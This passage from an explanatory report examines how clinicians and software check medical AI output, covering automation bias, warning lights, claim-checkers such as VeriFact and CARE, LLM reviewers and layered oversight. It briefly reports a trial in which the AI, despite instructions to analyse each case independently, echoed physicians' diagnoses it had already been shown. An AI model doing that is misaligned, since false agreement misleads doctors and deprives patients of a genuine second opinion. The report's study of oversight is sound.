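Measuring how clinicians perform without AI would at least reveal any loss of skill. Zhou's unit at Stanford, which does not use AI, tracks each endoscopist's detection rates and withdrawal times and tries to help those with low rates improve. A unit that does use AI could track the same figures separately for procedures done without it. Diagnosis is harder to monitor because there is no equally simple measure, so a hospital would have to give its doctors test cases to solve without AI.

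Medical schools can set such cases more easily, since students already sit exams. Yang and colleagues propose also requiring students to justify accepting or rejecting an AI suggestion, so that a correct answer alone does not earn full credit. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year students that combined a lecture on what AI can and cannot do with an exercise using an AI chatbot. Teaching about AI may not be enough, since wrong advice misled even physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

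No trial seems to have tested whether any of these measures preserves unaided skill over months or years. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work both with and without exposure to AI, in random order. Such a trial could also include a group with scheduled practice.

### Skills that can safely lapse

Doctors have given up skills before without lasting harm to patients. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, used to worry that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Now, 15 or 20 years later, he says they don't need to, because surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery.

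Ong and colleagues give the example of calculators, which people in the 1960s feared would destroy pupils' mathematical skills. Schools kept teaching the core skills and put more emphasis on higher-order reasoning. But AI is now moving into judgement, interpretation and communication, the skills doctors would otherwise have concentrated on once machines took over the routine work.

In Chehade's example, surgeons could safely lose the old skill only once they had another way to deal with complications. Similarly, clinicians can let a skill lapse if they don't need it when the AI is unavailable or to check the AI's work. The first condition may already be hard to meet. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, said at the same conference as Chehade, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

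Doctors probably don't need to remember billing codes, the layout of a referral letter or the doses of drugs they rarely prescribe, because they can look these up. They still need to be able to take a history, examine the patient, read a trial's methods and think of possible diagnoses without a list.

As long as clinicians are responsible for checking AI, how much skill they need depends on the kind of error. To reject a false alarm in a colonoscopy, an endoscopist only has to look at the spot the software has marked and recognise a harmless fold. To find an adenoma the software has missed, the endoscopist has to search the whole bowel as if the software were not there. Similarly, to notice that AI has left a diagnosis off a list or a symptom out of a note, a clinician has to work out independently what should be there.

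## What helps clinicians check AI better?

Even skilled clinicians miss errors in AI advice. A hospital can change how they check that advice by deciding what appears beside the AI's answer, when the answer appears and how much work it takes to check. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on written cases.

### Warning cues

One option is to show clinicians how reliable each answer is likely to be. Qazi and colleagues, who ran the earlier trial with planted errors, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases, each with a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation that the physicians could choose to consult. Three recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. A randomly chosen group also saw two cues about reliability.

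The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. A numerical rating and a traffic light appeared next to the recommendation. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average determined the light's colour. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

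Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, errors in half of the cases had lowered scores by 14.0 points. If errors lowered scores by a similar amount here, the cues made up for about half of the loss, though the interval allows for anything from a tenth to nearly all of it. The trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues, which matters because the reminder takes almost no resources, while the light needs three models to rate every answer.

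Warnings are also more useful when half of the advice is wrong, as it was here, than when errors are rare. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If 500 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, 400 of the 450 warnings are correct. If only 50 are wrong, 40 of the 135 warnings are correct. Clinicians may start to ignore warnings if seven in ten are false, as they may with sepsis alerts.

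### When the cue is wrong

A green light beside a wrong answer could be worse than no light. The rule for green is strict, but one of the three rating models, GPT-5.1, had also written the advice. In the trial it rated errors that the researchers had planted, but in ordinary use it would be rating its own, and the other two models might make the same mistakes. Averaging the ratings can also hide disagreement between the models. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the ratings are 100%, 100% and 70%, the average is 90% and the light is orange, just as it would be if all three ratings were 90%.

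Citations can mislead in a similar way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an LLM's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether the sources supported the LLM's answer, and apparent support was still a useful guide. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one source supported the answer, the LLM was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% for other questions.

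Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the LLM's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported it. There were few cases, and physicians who already doubted themselves may have been readier to see support in the sources. But the gap is large, and it fits Ashoo's distinction between checking a citation and checking a conclusion.

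Clinicians may respond more to warnings than to reassurance. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, clinicians agreed with the AI less often and took longer when it displayed low confidence. High confidence had no significant effect on agreement or time, but was associated with slightly worse performance, possibly because clinicians relied too much on an AI that was right about 80% of the time. This supports using cues that only warn. However, clinicians who are used to warnings may treat the absence of one as approval.

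### Who gives an opinion first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians do better if they see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. The 27 in the AI-first group could use the AI from the start. The 43 in the AI-second group wrote their own answers using ordinary references, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and then kept or revised their answers.

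The AI also compared the two opinions in a table of the proposed diagnoses, showing whether each came from the physician, the AI or both, with brief evidence for and against. The table directs attention to disagreements. If the physician suspects a heart attack and the AI suspects a clot in the lung, the physician can see which findings favour each and question the AI about them. The AI-second group was meant to see the table automatically, while the AI-first group could choose to see it.

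Physicians in the AI-second group averaged 75% using only conventional resources and 82% after they saw the AI. Some of that improvement may have come from taking a second look at the case. The AI-first group averaged 85%, but the difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance.

The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians who copied it would have scored well. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so the trial shows physicians using good advice but provides little evidence about whether they would catch bad advice. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores in the AI-second group rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12.

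It is also unclear how much the comparison table helped, because no group used the new system without it. The AI did, however, fail to produce the table in 10% of AI-second cases. An earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary version of the LLM found no significant benefit, and Everett and colleagues credit their new design for the improvement. But about a third of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one.

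People who see an opinion before forming their own may anchor on it, meaning that they stay too close to it. Everett and colleagues suspected that this happened in the AI-first group but did not measure it. They did find signs that physicians' opinions swayed the AI, even though they had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of 29 cases where the AI had received those answers, its analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matched cases where it had not received them.

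The AI agreed with the physician partly because it had already received the physician's answers, so a doctor who took its agreement for a second opinion would gain confidence for no good reason. The software could avoid this by having the AI complete its analysis before receiving those answers.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing interrupts quick acceptance so that people think a problem through. One form requires clinicians to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains that medicine and aviation already use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. Software can also delay an answer or prompt users to say why it might be wrong. People often find the most effective methods frustrating.

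Cognitive forcing can also make people reject good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which forcing reduced reliance on both wrong and correct AI predictions. Overall, people who used the AI with forcing did not do significantly better than those who had no AI.

Results in medicine have been disappointing so far. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's classification first, and the other half had to give their own before seeing it. The researchers told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, then made its accuracy fall from 90% on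 the first ten recordings to 60% on the second ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten.

Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so participants' scores there were the share of answers they overrode. Those who made their own judgement first scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The initial judgements of those who judged first had not become significantly less accurate over the experiment, but they often gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's.

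Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI, perhaps because of the 96% figure. If so, showing an AI's accuracy, as Qazi and colleagues did, could increase trust when the figure is high. Only six of the 48 participants said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable.

A system that fails completely differs from a working system that makes occasional errors. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, which may have confused people. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another study in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry. Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer protects the patient only if clinicians keep a correct judgement when the AI disagrees.

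### Explanations that make checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. The paper's example is a maze. If an AI reports only that there is a way through, the user must either believe it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the user can quickly check whether the line crosses a wall.

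Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded from five maze experiments with 731 people that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. In easy mazes, an explanation that drew the AI's path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In harder mazes, where following the path saved more work, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw it. They also accepted fewer when the explanation was easier to follow or when a correct answer earned them more money. If checking takes about as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the answer without checking it.

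Some AI explanations in medicine make an answer easy to check. If an AI summary gives a patient's potassium on Tuesday as 5.9 and links to the laboratory result, the doctor can check the figure in seconds without searching the record. A diagnosis is harder to check. An LLM might diagnose pneumonia in a breathless patient because of a fever and a raised white blood cell count. The doctor can confirm both facts, but must also notice the swollen ankles that the explanation leaves out and consider whether they point to heart failure, which is nearly as much work as making the diagnosis.

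Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons of people working with AI explanations. In all five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people with AI also did better than either alone when the AI gave no explanations. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and only one of the 29 comparisons, on sepsis treatment, was medical.

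Explanations of AI output have often given clinicians little extra help. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) describes a trial published in JAMA in 2023, in which a standard AI model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians' accuracy did not recover even when explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI. Adding a visual explanation raised it only to 88.5%, a difference that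 could be due to chance.

Explanations may also raise confidence more than accuracy. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians became significantly more confident, but not significantly more accurate, when they used an AI designed to show its reasoning.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

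| What radiologists saw | Accuracy of GPT-4's main diagnosis | Gain over no AI (points) | Agreement with wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | +2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning accepted about as many wrong diagnoses as those who saw almost no explanation. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, and two analyses that accounted for this gave different results. The reasoning had no significant benefit when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally correct or incorrect in every format, but it did have a significant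 benefit in a separate analysis that adjusted for correctness.

The ranked lists are a clearer concern. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can seem complete, so radiologists stop looking for others.

The wording of advice may matter too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians chose between medical and police help for someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When it gave only a descriptive flag, their decisions stayed unbiased, perhaps because they still had to decide for themselves.

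### Faster review screens

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to speed up checking through screen layout. Their software drafts reports for patients with long-term conditions about how well they are keeping to their treatment. An LLM writes the text from medication lists, device readings and a short dialogue, and the software shows a chart of the relevant data beside each section. A doctor who reads that a patient's blood pressure rose this week can compare the sentence with the chart and correct it immediately. The software also labels urgent cases, including any patient who has missed an essential check such as a daily blood pressure reading.

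Three physicians each reviewed eight draft reports. They rated the drafts 4.86 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant the quality of their own manual reports, and changed about 8.3% of the content. They raised one minor safety concern and no serious ones. But they rated the time and effort saved at 4.79, no better than writing the reports themselves, which typically took at least 15 minutes each. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". The physicians checked everything, however accurate the drafts were, because they remained responsible for what the patient received.

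That explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. The physicians rated the time saving themselves, and no group reviewed drafts without being responsible for them. After eight reports, a physician has little basis for deciding which parts are safe to skim. The charts did not reduce the number of checks, though they may have made each one easier.

Zhang and colleagues propose that physicians could use the AI's confidence ratings to decide which passages to check. This could save time, but an error in a passage rated high-confidence might then reach the patient unchecked. Selective checking would be safe only if the AI gave low confidence ratings to nearly all the passages with serious errors.

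### What suits a busy clinic

The physicians in Everett and colleagues' study spent more than ten minutes on each case, which would use up most of a short appointment. A full comparison of opinions therefore makes more sense for a patient whose diagnosis is unclear than for one with a routine complaint such as a sore throat. Time pressure can also encourage over-reliance on AI, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review.

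For everyday use, the most promising method is to link each statement in a note or summary to the relevant line in the record or moment in the recording. Clinicians can then check a fact much faster than if they had to search for it, but the links cannot reveal omissions.

Asking clinicians for their diagnosis before they see the AI's answer adds little work where they have to record one anyway, as in Penda's clinics. It is a reasonable way to keep them in practice at diagnosing, though the evidence that it catches more errors is weak. The evidence for warning lights is stronger, but a clinic would need to find out how often they are wrong on its own cases before relying on them.

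None of the trials of these methods followed clinicians over months of use or measured patient outcomes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of LLM support have used written cases or structured tasks. The clinicians in those studies therefore had no patient waiting or other work to do.

Clinicians could find an AI tool's errors harder to catch after months of good advice from it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. A clinician who has used a good tool for six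 months will have seen far more than ten correct suggestions in a row.

Clinicians may also find ways around a check once it becomes routine. If they must enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, some may eventually type the first thing that comes to mind to reach the next screen. A trial of about an hour is unlikely to detect this.

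## Can software catch AI errors before anyone acts on them?

Clinicians get tired and take shortcuts, but a program checks every note the same way. Four kinds of automated validation can check an AI output before anyone acts on it. Fixed rules test doses, allergies and units. Claim-checking software compares each statement with the patient's record. A second model can review the first one's output. A system can also withhold an output, or pass it to someone else, when confidence in it is low.

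### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares a value with a limit or a list. Suppose an LLM drafts a discharge prescription for a woman with an underactive thyroid and writes "levothyroxine 100 mg", about 1,000 times the usual dose of 100 micrograms. A program reads the drug, the number and the unit, looks up the permitted range and blocks the line. If the draft also contains amoxicillin, another rule looks up its drug family, finds penicillin on her allergy list and raises a warning. Neither rule needs an LLM, and a pharmacist can see exactly what triggered each one.

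Rules catch only the kinds of errors that someone anticipated. One of the AI scribes that Fox and colleagues tested halved a dose of paracetamol, which a maximum-dose rule would have missed. A drug-interaction rule would also miss the 82-year-old man's ibuprofen, because it isn't on his medication list.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) combined fixed rules with looser checks in software that helps experts write damage reports on medical devices. Before the LLM writes, rules test whether the input is complete. For example, input that contains a safety-critical word must also give the type of failure and a risk category. Afterwards, the software checks that dates, identifiers and numbers in the draft match the source exactly, and compares free text with the source by similarity of meaning. It detected just over 83% of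 the hallucinations in structured items and 72% of those in free text. These rates may not carry over to patients' notes, because the reports are about equipment. But a hospital could use the same design to prevent an LLM from drafting a discharge letter until someone has completed the medication list.

Fixed rules can also check quotations. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked 14 LLMs to answer 222 invented clinical questions based on four guidelines and to quote their evidence. A program first checks whether the quoted words appear in the guideline, and an LLM then judges whether they support the claim. These are the first two of Ashoo's three steps. The doctor still has to do the third, which is to judge whether the conclusion applies to the patient.

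### Checking each claim against the record

Most of a clinical note is prose, which fixed rules cannot interpret. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Stanford that checks prose one claim at a time. In one example, an LLM summarized the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. According to the summary, he was intubated (staff put a breathing tube into his windpipe) because his septic shock was worsening.

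VeriFact uses an LLM to split the summary into short claims, each containing one assertion, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock." It does the same to the other notes in the patient's record and stores the results as a searchable database of facts. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts. The LLM then compares the claim with those facts, labels it supported, not supported (contradicted or only partly backed) or not addressed, and gives a reason.

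The nursing notes stated that staff had intubated the man for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the claim not supported. It found support for 27 of the summary's 30 claims and labelled one other not supported. The record did not address the remaining claim, about whether he had been vomiting.

Finding the relevant facts matters as much as judging a claim against them. In one configuration, VeriFact agreed with clinicians on 71% of claims when it retrieved five facts for each and on 89% when it retrieved 50. Errors can also arise when an LLM splits text into claims. From a sentence listing several tests and several negative findings, the LLM extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) found in *FactEHR* that models differ widely in how well they split clinical notes into facts.

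### How well VeriFact agrees with clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 100 patients from a public database of intensive care records. Each patient had two summaries, one written by a clinician and one by an LLM. The summaries contained 13,290 statements according to the preprint, and 13,070 in the final version of the data set, described in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026). Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label was used. If all three disagreed, other clinicians settled the label. The first round of labelling took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours.

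| Statements from LLM-written summaries | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's best agreement with the final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

NEJM AI published the study in December 2025, and Fox and colleagues cite a best result of 93.2% from that version. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but their comparison favours the software. They compared clinicians with one another but compared VeriFact with a majority vote, which evens out individual quirks. A single clinician would probably also agree with the majority more often than with one colleague. The results are consistent with VeriFact being about as good as a clinician at this task, which is still impressive given that the preprint's model, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024.

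Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well software catches errors when most statements are correct. On the 77-year-old's summary, a program that labelled every claim as supported would have agreed with VeriFact 90% of the time and caught no errors. Clinicians also found the doubtful statements hard to judge. Where at least one of the three chose "not supported", they agreed only about a third of the time, partly because this group excludes every statement that all three thought was supported.

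A smaller test deals with this better by using equal numbers of supported and unsupported facts. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), clinicians agreed with a newer claim-checker on all ten facts it had labelled supported and nine of the ten it had labelled unsupported. With only 20 facts, the true rate of agreement could be from about 76% to 99%.

VeriFact cannot find omissions, because it checks only claims in the text. It also treats the record as true, so an old mistake there will count as support for the same mistake in a new note. If a clinician edits the draft to add something the patient has just said, the record will not contain it. On the human-written summaries, which drew on information missing from the database, agreement on single claims was about 79% even when Chung and colleagues merged the two negative labels.

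Verdicts on claims about causes are especially unstable. According to one summary, a patient was confused because he had taken the sleeping pill Ambien instead of methadone. A nurse had recorded the mix-up, but doctors had attributed the confusion to infection. VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported" when it listed the retrieved facts by relevance, and "supported" when it listed them by date.

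*Dossier: Fact Checking in Electronic Health Records while Preserving Patient Privacy* turns a claim into a database query, so the LLM never receives the patient's record and a doctor can read the rows the query returns. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* checks answers to medical questions against retrieved passages and rewrites the claims that fail, up to three times.

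### From scores to flags

A claim-checker scores or labels statements, but a hospital still has to decide which ones to flag. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a way to set the threshold for flagging. An LLM grades each sentence of a summary five times on whether the source supports it, and the software averages the grades. The developers then test the software on example documents with known errors. They choose the threshold that flags the fewest sentences while keeping the risk that a document contains an unflagged hallucination below a set limit, such as 15%.

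At that limit, CARE flagged between 8% and 24% of summary sentences across five collections of documents and caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinations. The limit holds on average for documents like the examples, so a hospital that changes its note templates or adds a specialty has to set the threshold again.

CARE also flags possible omissions by highlighting source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary. For consultation transcripts, it highlighted 29% of the source. For one hospital's discharge summaries, which condense many notes, it highlighted 66%, or about 236 sentences per patient. A summary is of little use to a doctor who has to read two-thirds of the record to check it.

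### A second model as reviewer

The simplest automated reviewer is another LLM that reads the transcript and the draft and lists any problems. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such LLM judges, describes one that rated a summary of patient records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. Its ratings agreed closely with theirs.

LLM reviewers are worse at catching omissions than other errors. Fox and colleagues gave them pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error and counted how often they scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight designs, the reviewers scored 79% to 94% when information had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when it had been removed. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not help much.

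It helped to change the task so that the reviewer first listed the facts established in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which gave it something definite to check. One version of this method detected 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both still missed most omissions and performed poorly when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

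In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians chose three key facts for each of 30 hospital patients, and several LLMs voted on whether a summary contained each fact. The paper reports that the LLMs' agreement with a panel of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert, as measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a good way to test a system, but it is less practical for checking every summary because a clinician has to read the record first to choose the facts.

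The strict and lenient reviews in Fox and colleagues' audit of three scribes showed that a reviewer's instructions also matter. A hospital that buys a scribe "checked by a second AI" knows very little about that check unless it knows what the second AI was told to let through.

### Why a model may miss its own mistakes

Some LLM errors are random, and having the model review its draft, or write several versions and compare them, may catch these. Other errors come from what the model learned in training. Suppose a patient with high blood pressure takes hydroxyzine for itching, and the LLM writes hydralazine, a blood pressure drug with a similar name. If the error occurred because hydralazine fits the patient's diagnosis, the same association will favor the wrong name when the model reviews the sentence. Five versions may all contain the same error, and their agreement could wrongly suggest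 that the drug name is correct.

Sigloch and Benzmüller make this argument against self-checking in general. The CARE experiments give some idea of how much shared errors can matter. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to label the example documents and the smaller GPT-5-mini to grade new ones. When they deliberately added label errors that matched the grader's mistakes, the share of documents with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27% in one collection, above the limit of 15%.

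Outside evidence helps an LLM catch errors. VeriFact used the same LLM to write the summaries, split them and judge them, but gave it facts from the record for the judging step. A medication list that included hydroxyzine would contradict the mistake, whichever model read it. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* provides draft instructions for when a patient asks a chatbot to check its previous answer. That check is also more useful if the chatbot looks up sources than if it only rereads its answer.

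A model used to check another model's output should share fewer of its tendencies if it comes from a different developer, though models trained on much of the same text will still have some in common. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* used a panel of five LLMs to check claims about cancer research. Fewer hallucinations got through when more of the models had to accept a claim, and the panel matched human experts best when at least four of the five had to accept it.

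### Abstaining and escalating

Software can show confidence ratings to the clinician, as with the traffic lights in Qazi and colleagues' trial, or use them to determine whether anyone sees the output. A system that gives no answer is said to abstain. Heydari and Alavi describe a urology system that looks up medical texts before it answers. It gave no answer when asked about "Aadhises", a disease the researchers had made up.

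Abstaining works well for a single question but badly for a long document, because one doubtful sentence can lead the software to reject the whole document. When Bedi and colleagues had the software reject whole summaries to meet the same 15% limit, it rejected between 28% and 84% of them, including many that contained no hallucinations.

The other option is to escalate the case to a stronger model or a person. Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) tested this at Optum, a US health services company, in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, using 250 synthetic consultations. A small model running on a single computer drafted a note for each consultation. A separate LLM checked each draft for factual support, completeness and structure, and sent back those that failed with comments. Within three attempts, 188 notes passed. The other 62 went to GPT-4.1, a larger model,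 after which 249 of the 250 had passed.

The reviewer clearly helped the small model, which passed only 27% of the time on its first attempt. All 13 of the small model's critical hallucinations were in notes that the reviewer rejected, but this shows less about safety than it seems to, because the reviewer also determined what counted as a critical hallucination. Any it missed would be in the accepted notes and left out of the count. Fatehi and colleagues acknowledge that passing their test does not establish that a note is clinically correct.

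### Heavier checks where mistakes do most harm

Selective verification gives the most checking to the findings that could do the most harm if they were wrong. In a discharge summary, a mistake in the line "apixaban 5 mg twice daily", the dose of a blood thinner, could cause a stroke or a serious bleed, so that line might go through a dose rule, a comparison with the drug chart, a second model and a pharmacist. A mistake in "slept well" would probably do no harm, so that line might get only one automated check.

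*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a system built this way around a core of fixed rules. Cheap models sort the incoming material, mid-range models screen it, the strongest models examine only risky or ambiguous cases, and people review whatever is still unresolved. This spares reviewers many false alarms, but every tier can discard a real error before a person sees it.

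The right trade-off between missed errors and false alarms also depends on the content. *CuraView* (2026), a hallucination detector for discharge summaries, reports that it caught 90.9% of errors (its recall) and that 76.5% of its flags were correct (its precision). The paper recommends favouring recall for medication doses, even if that means more false alarms, and giving precision more weight in routine document review, where physicians have little time.

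Someone still has to decide which findings are critical, and models do this poorly without guidance. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details, agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.18). With a written grading guide, two models reached a kappa of 0.66. Even a good guide can give the wrong grade for a particular patient. For example, a mention of a supermarket painkiller seems trivial in most notes but matters a great deal when the patient is about to start a blood thinner.

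### A hospital pilot

Stanford Health Care has tried a tool called MedAgentBrief on a general medicine ward with 11 attending physicians. The tool used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft discharge summaries, refine them and check them for hallucinations, according to the medical reference company epocrates. It linked each statement to its source note and emailed the drafts overnight to the physicians, who could use, edit or ignore them.

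Over ten weeks, hallucinations were rare, but physicians reported some omissions and inaccuracies, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. One would expect this from a check aimed at hallucinations, but the pilot cannot show how much the check contributed because no group received drafts without it. According to the trade publication TechTarget, average scores for work exhaustion fell and more than 65% of the clinicians thought they had saved time, but the time saved was not statistically significant.

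### How much protection layers add

Suppose software and then a clinician check 1,000 AI outputs, 30 of which contain a serious error. If the software catches 70% of the errors, 9 remain. If the clinician catches 40% of those, about 5 remain (30 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 5.4). A clinician working without the software, at the same 40% rate, would leave 18.

This multiplication assumes that the clinician is as good at finding the errors the software missed as at finding errors in general. If the missed errors are the hard cases and the clinician catches only 15% of them, about 8 remain per 1,000 outputs, and the clinician's review has removed only one or two. Layers protect patients only to the extent that they fail independently. For example, VeriFact and a doctor who compares a note with the chart will both miss a mistake that is already in the chart.

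A small study by Bedi and colleagues gives some indication of how independently software and clinicians catch errors. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews of AI summaries, about half of them with CARE's flags. Without flags, they found 50.4% of the omissions. In the reviews with flags, CARE highlighted 56.7% and the clinicians found a further 22.3%, about half of what CARE had missed. The omissions that CARE missed were therefore apparently no harder for clinicians to find than omissions in general. In total, CARE flagged or the clinicians found 79.0% of the omissions, and reviews with flags took no longer than those without.

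CARE's flags did not clearly lead to better summaries. An automated check of the edited versions found similar reductions in omissions with and without the flags, and clinicians corrected hallucinated sentences about as often whether or not CARE had flagged them.

False alarms make that less likely. If the software in the illustrative example also flags 5% of the 970 sound outputs, it adds about 49 false alarms to the 21 correct flags, so only about 30% of the flags are true. That share is realistic, since CARE's results on consultation notes imply that about 28% of the sentences it flagged as hallucinations were flagged correctly. If clinicians responded by dismissing a third of the true flags along with the false ones, 7 serious errors would get through again and the total left would rise from about 5 to about 12.

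As with the warning lights, a larger share of flags is false when errors are rarer, so this problem gets worse as the AI improves. If only 3 outputs in 1,000 contained a serious error, about 4% of the software's flags would be correct. To keep that figure at 30%, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.5% without missing any more errors.

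## How can a hospital or clinic organise its checks?

A hospital that adds error-flagging software to its ambient scribe won't know whether 4% or 30% of the flags are correct unless somebody counts. Somebody also has to decide how many errors by the scribe are acceptable, and needs the power to turn it off if it makes more.

In a 2026 commentary in npj Digital Medicine, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that involving a clinician is not enough for meaningful oversight. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they say clinicians also need knowledge of the system, enough time to check its output, authority to dispute its advice and a practical way to intervene.

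A doctor who uses an ambient scribe may need to know, for example, that the product mixes up similar drug names. The doctor also needs enough time to read the draft before the next patient comes in, and the authority to rewrite the note and get recurring faults fixed. The doctor can intervene in practice only if no one acts on the draft before it is signed, and if the clinic can still run with the scribe off.

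Doctors can provide few of these conditions for themselves. An endoscopist may be unable to inspect an AI system's training data, change its updates or detect drift, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out. The organisation has to do this work, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* proposes that it start before purchase and continue until the hospital retires the system. An invented hospital group with 200 doctors might divide the life of a scribe into these stages:

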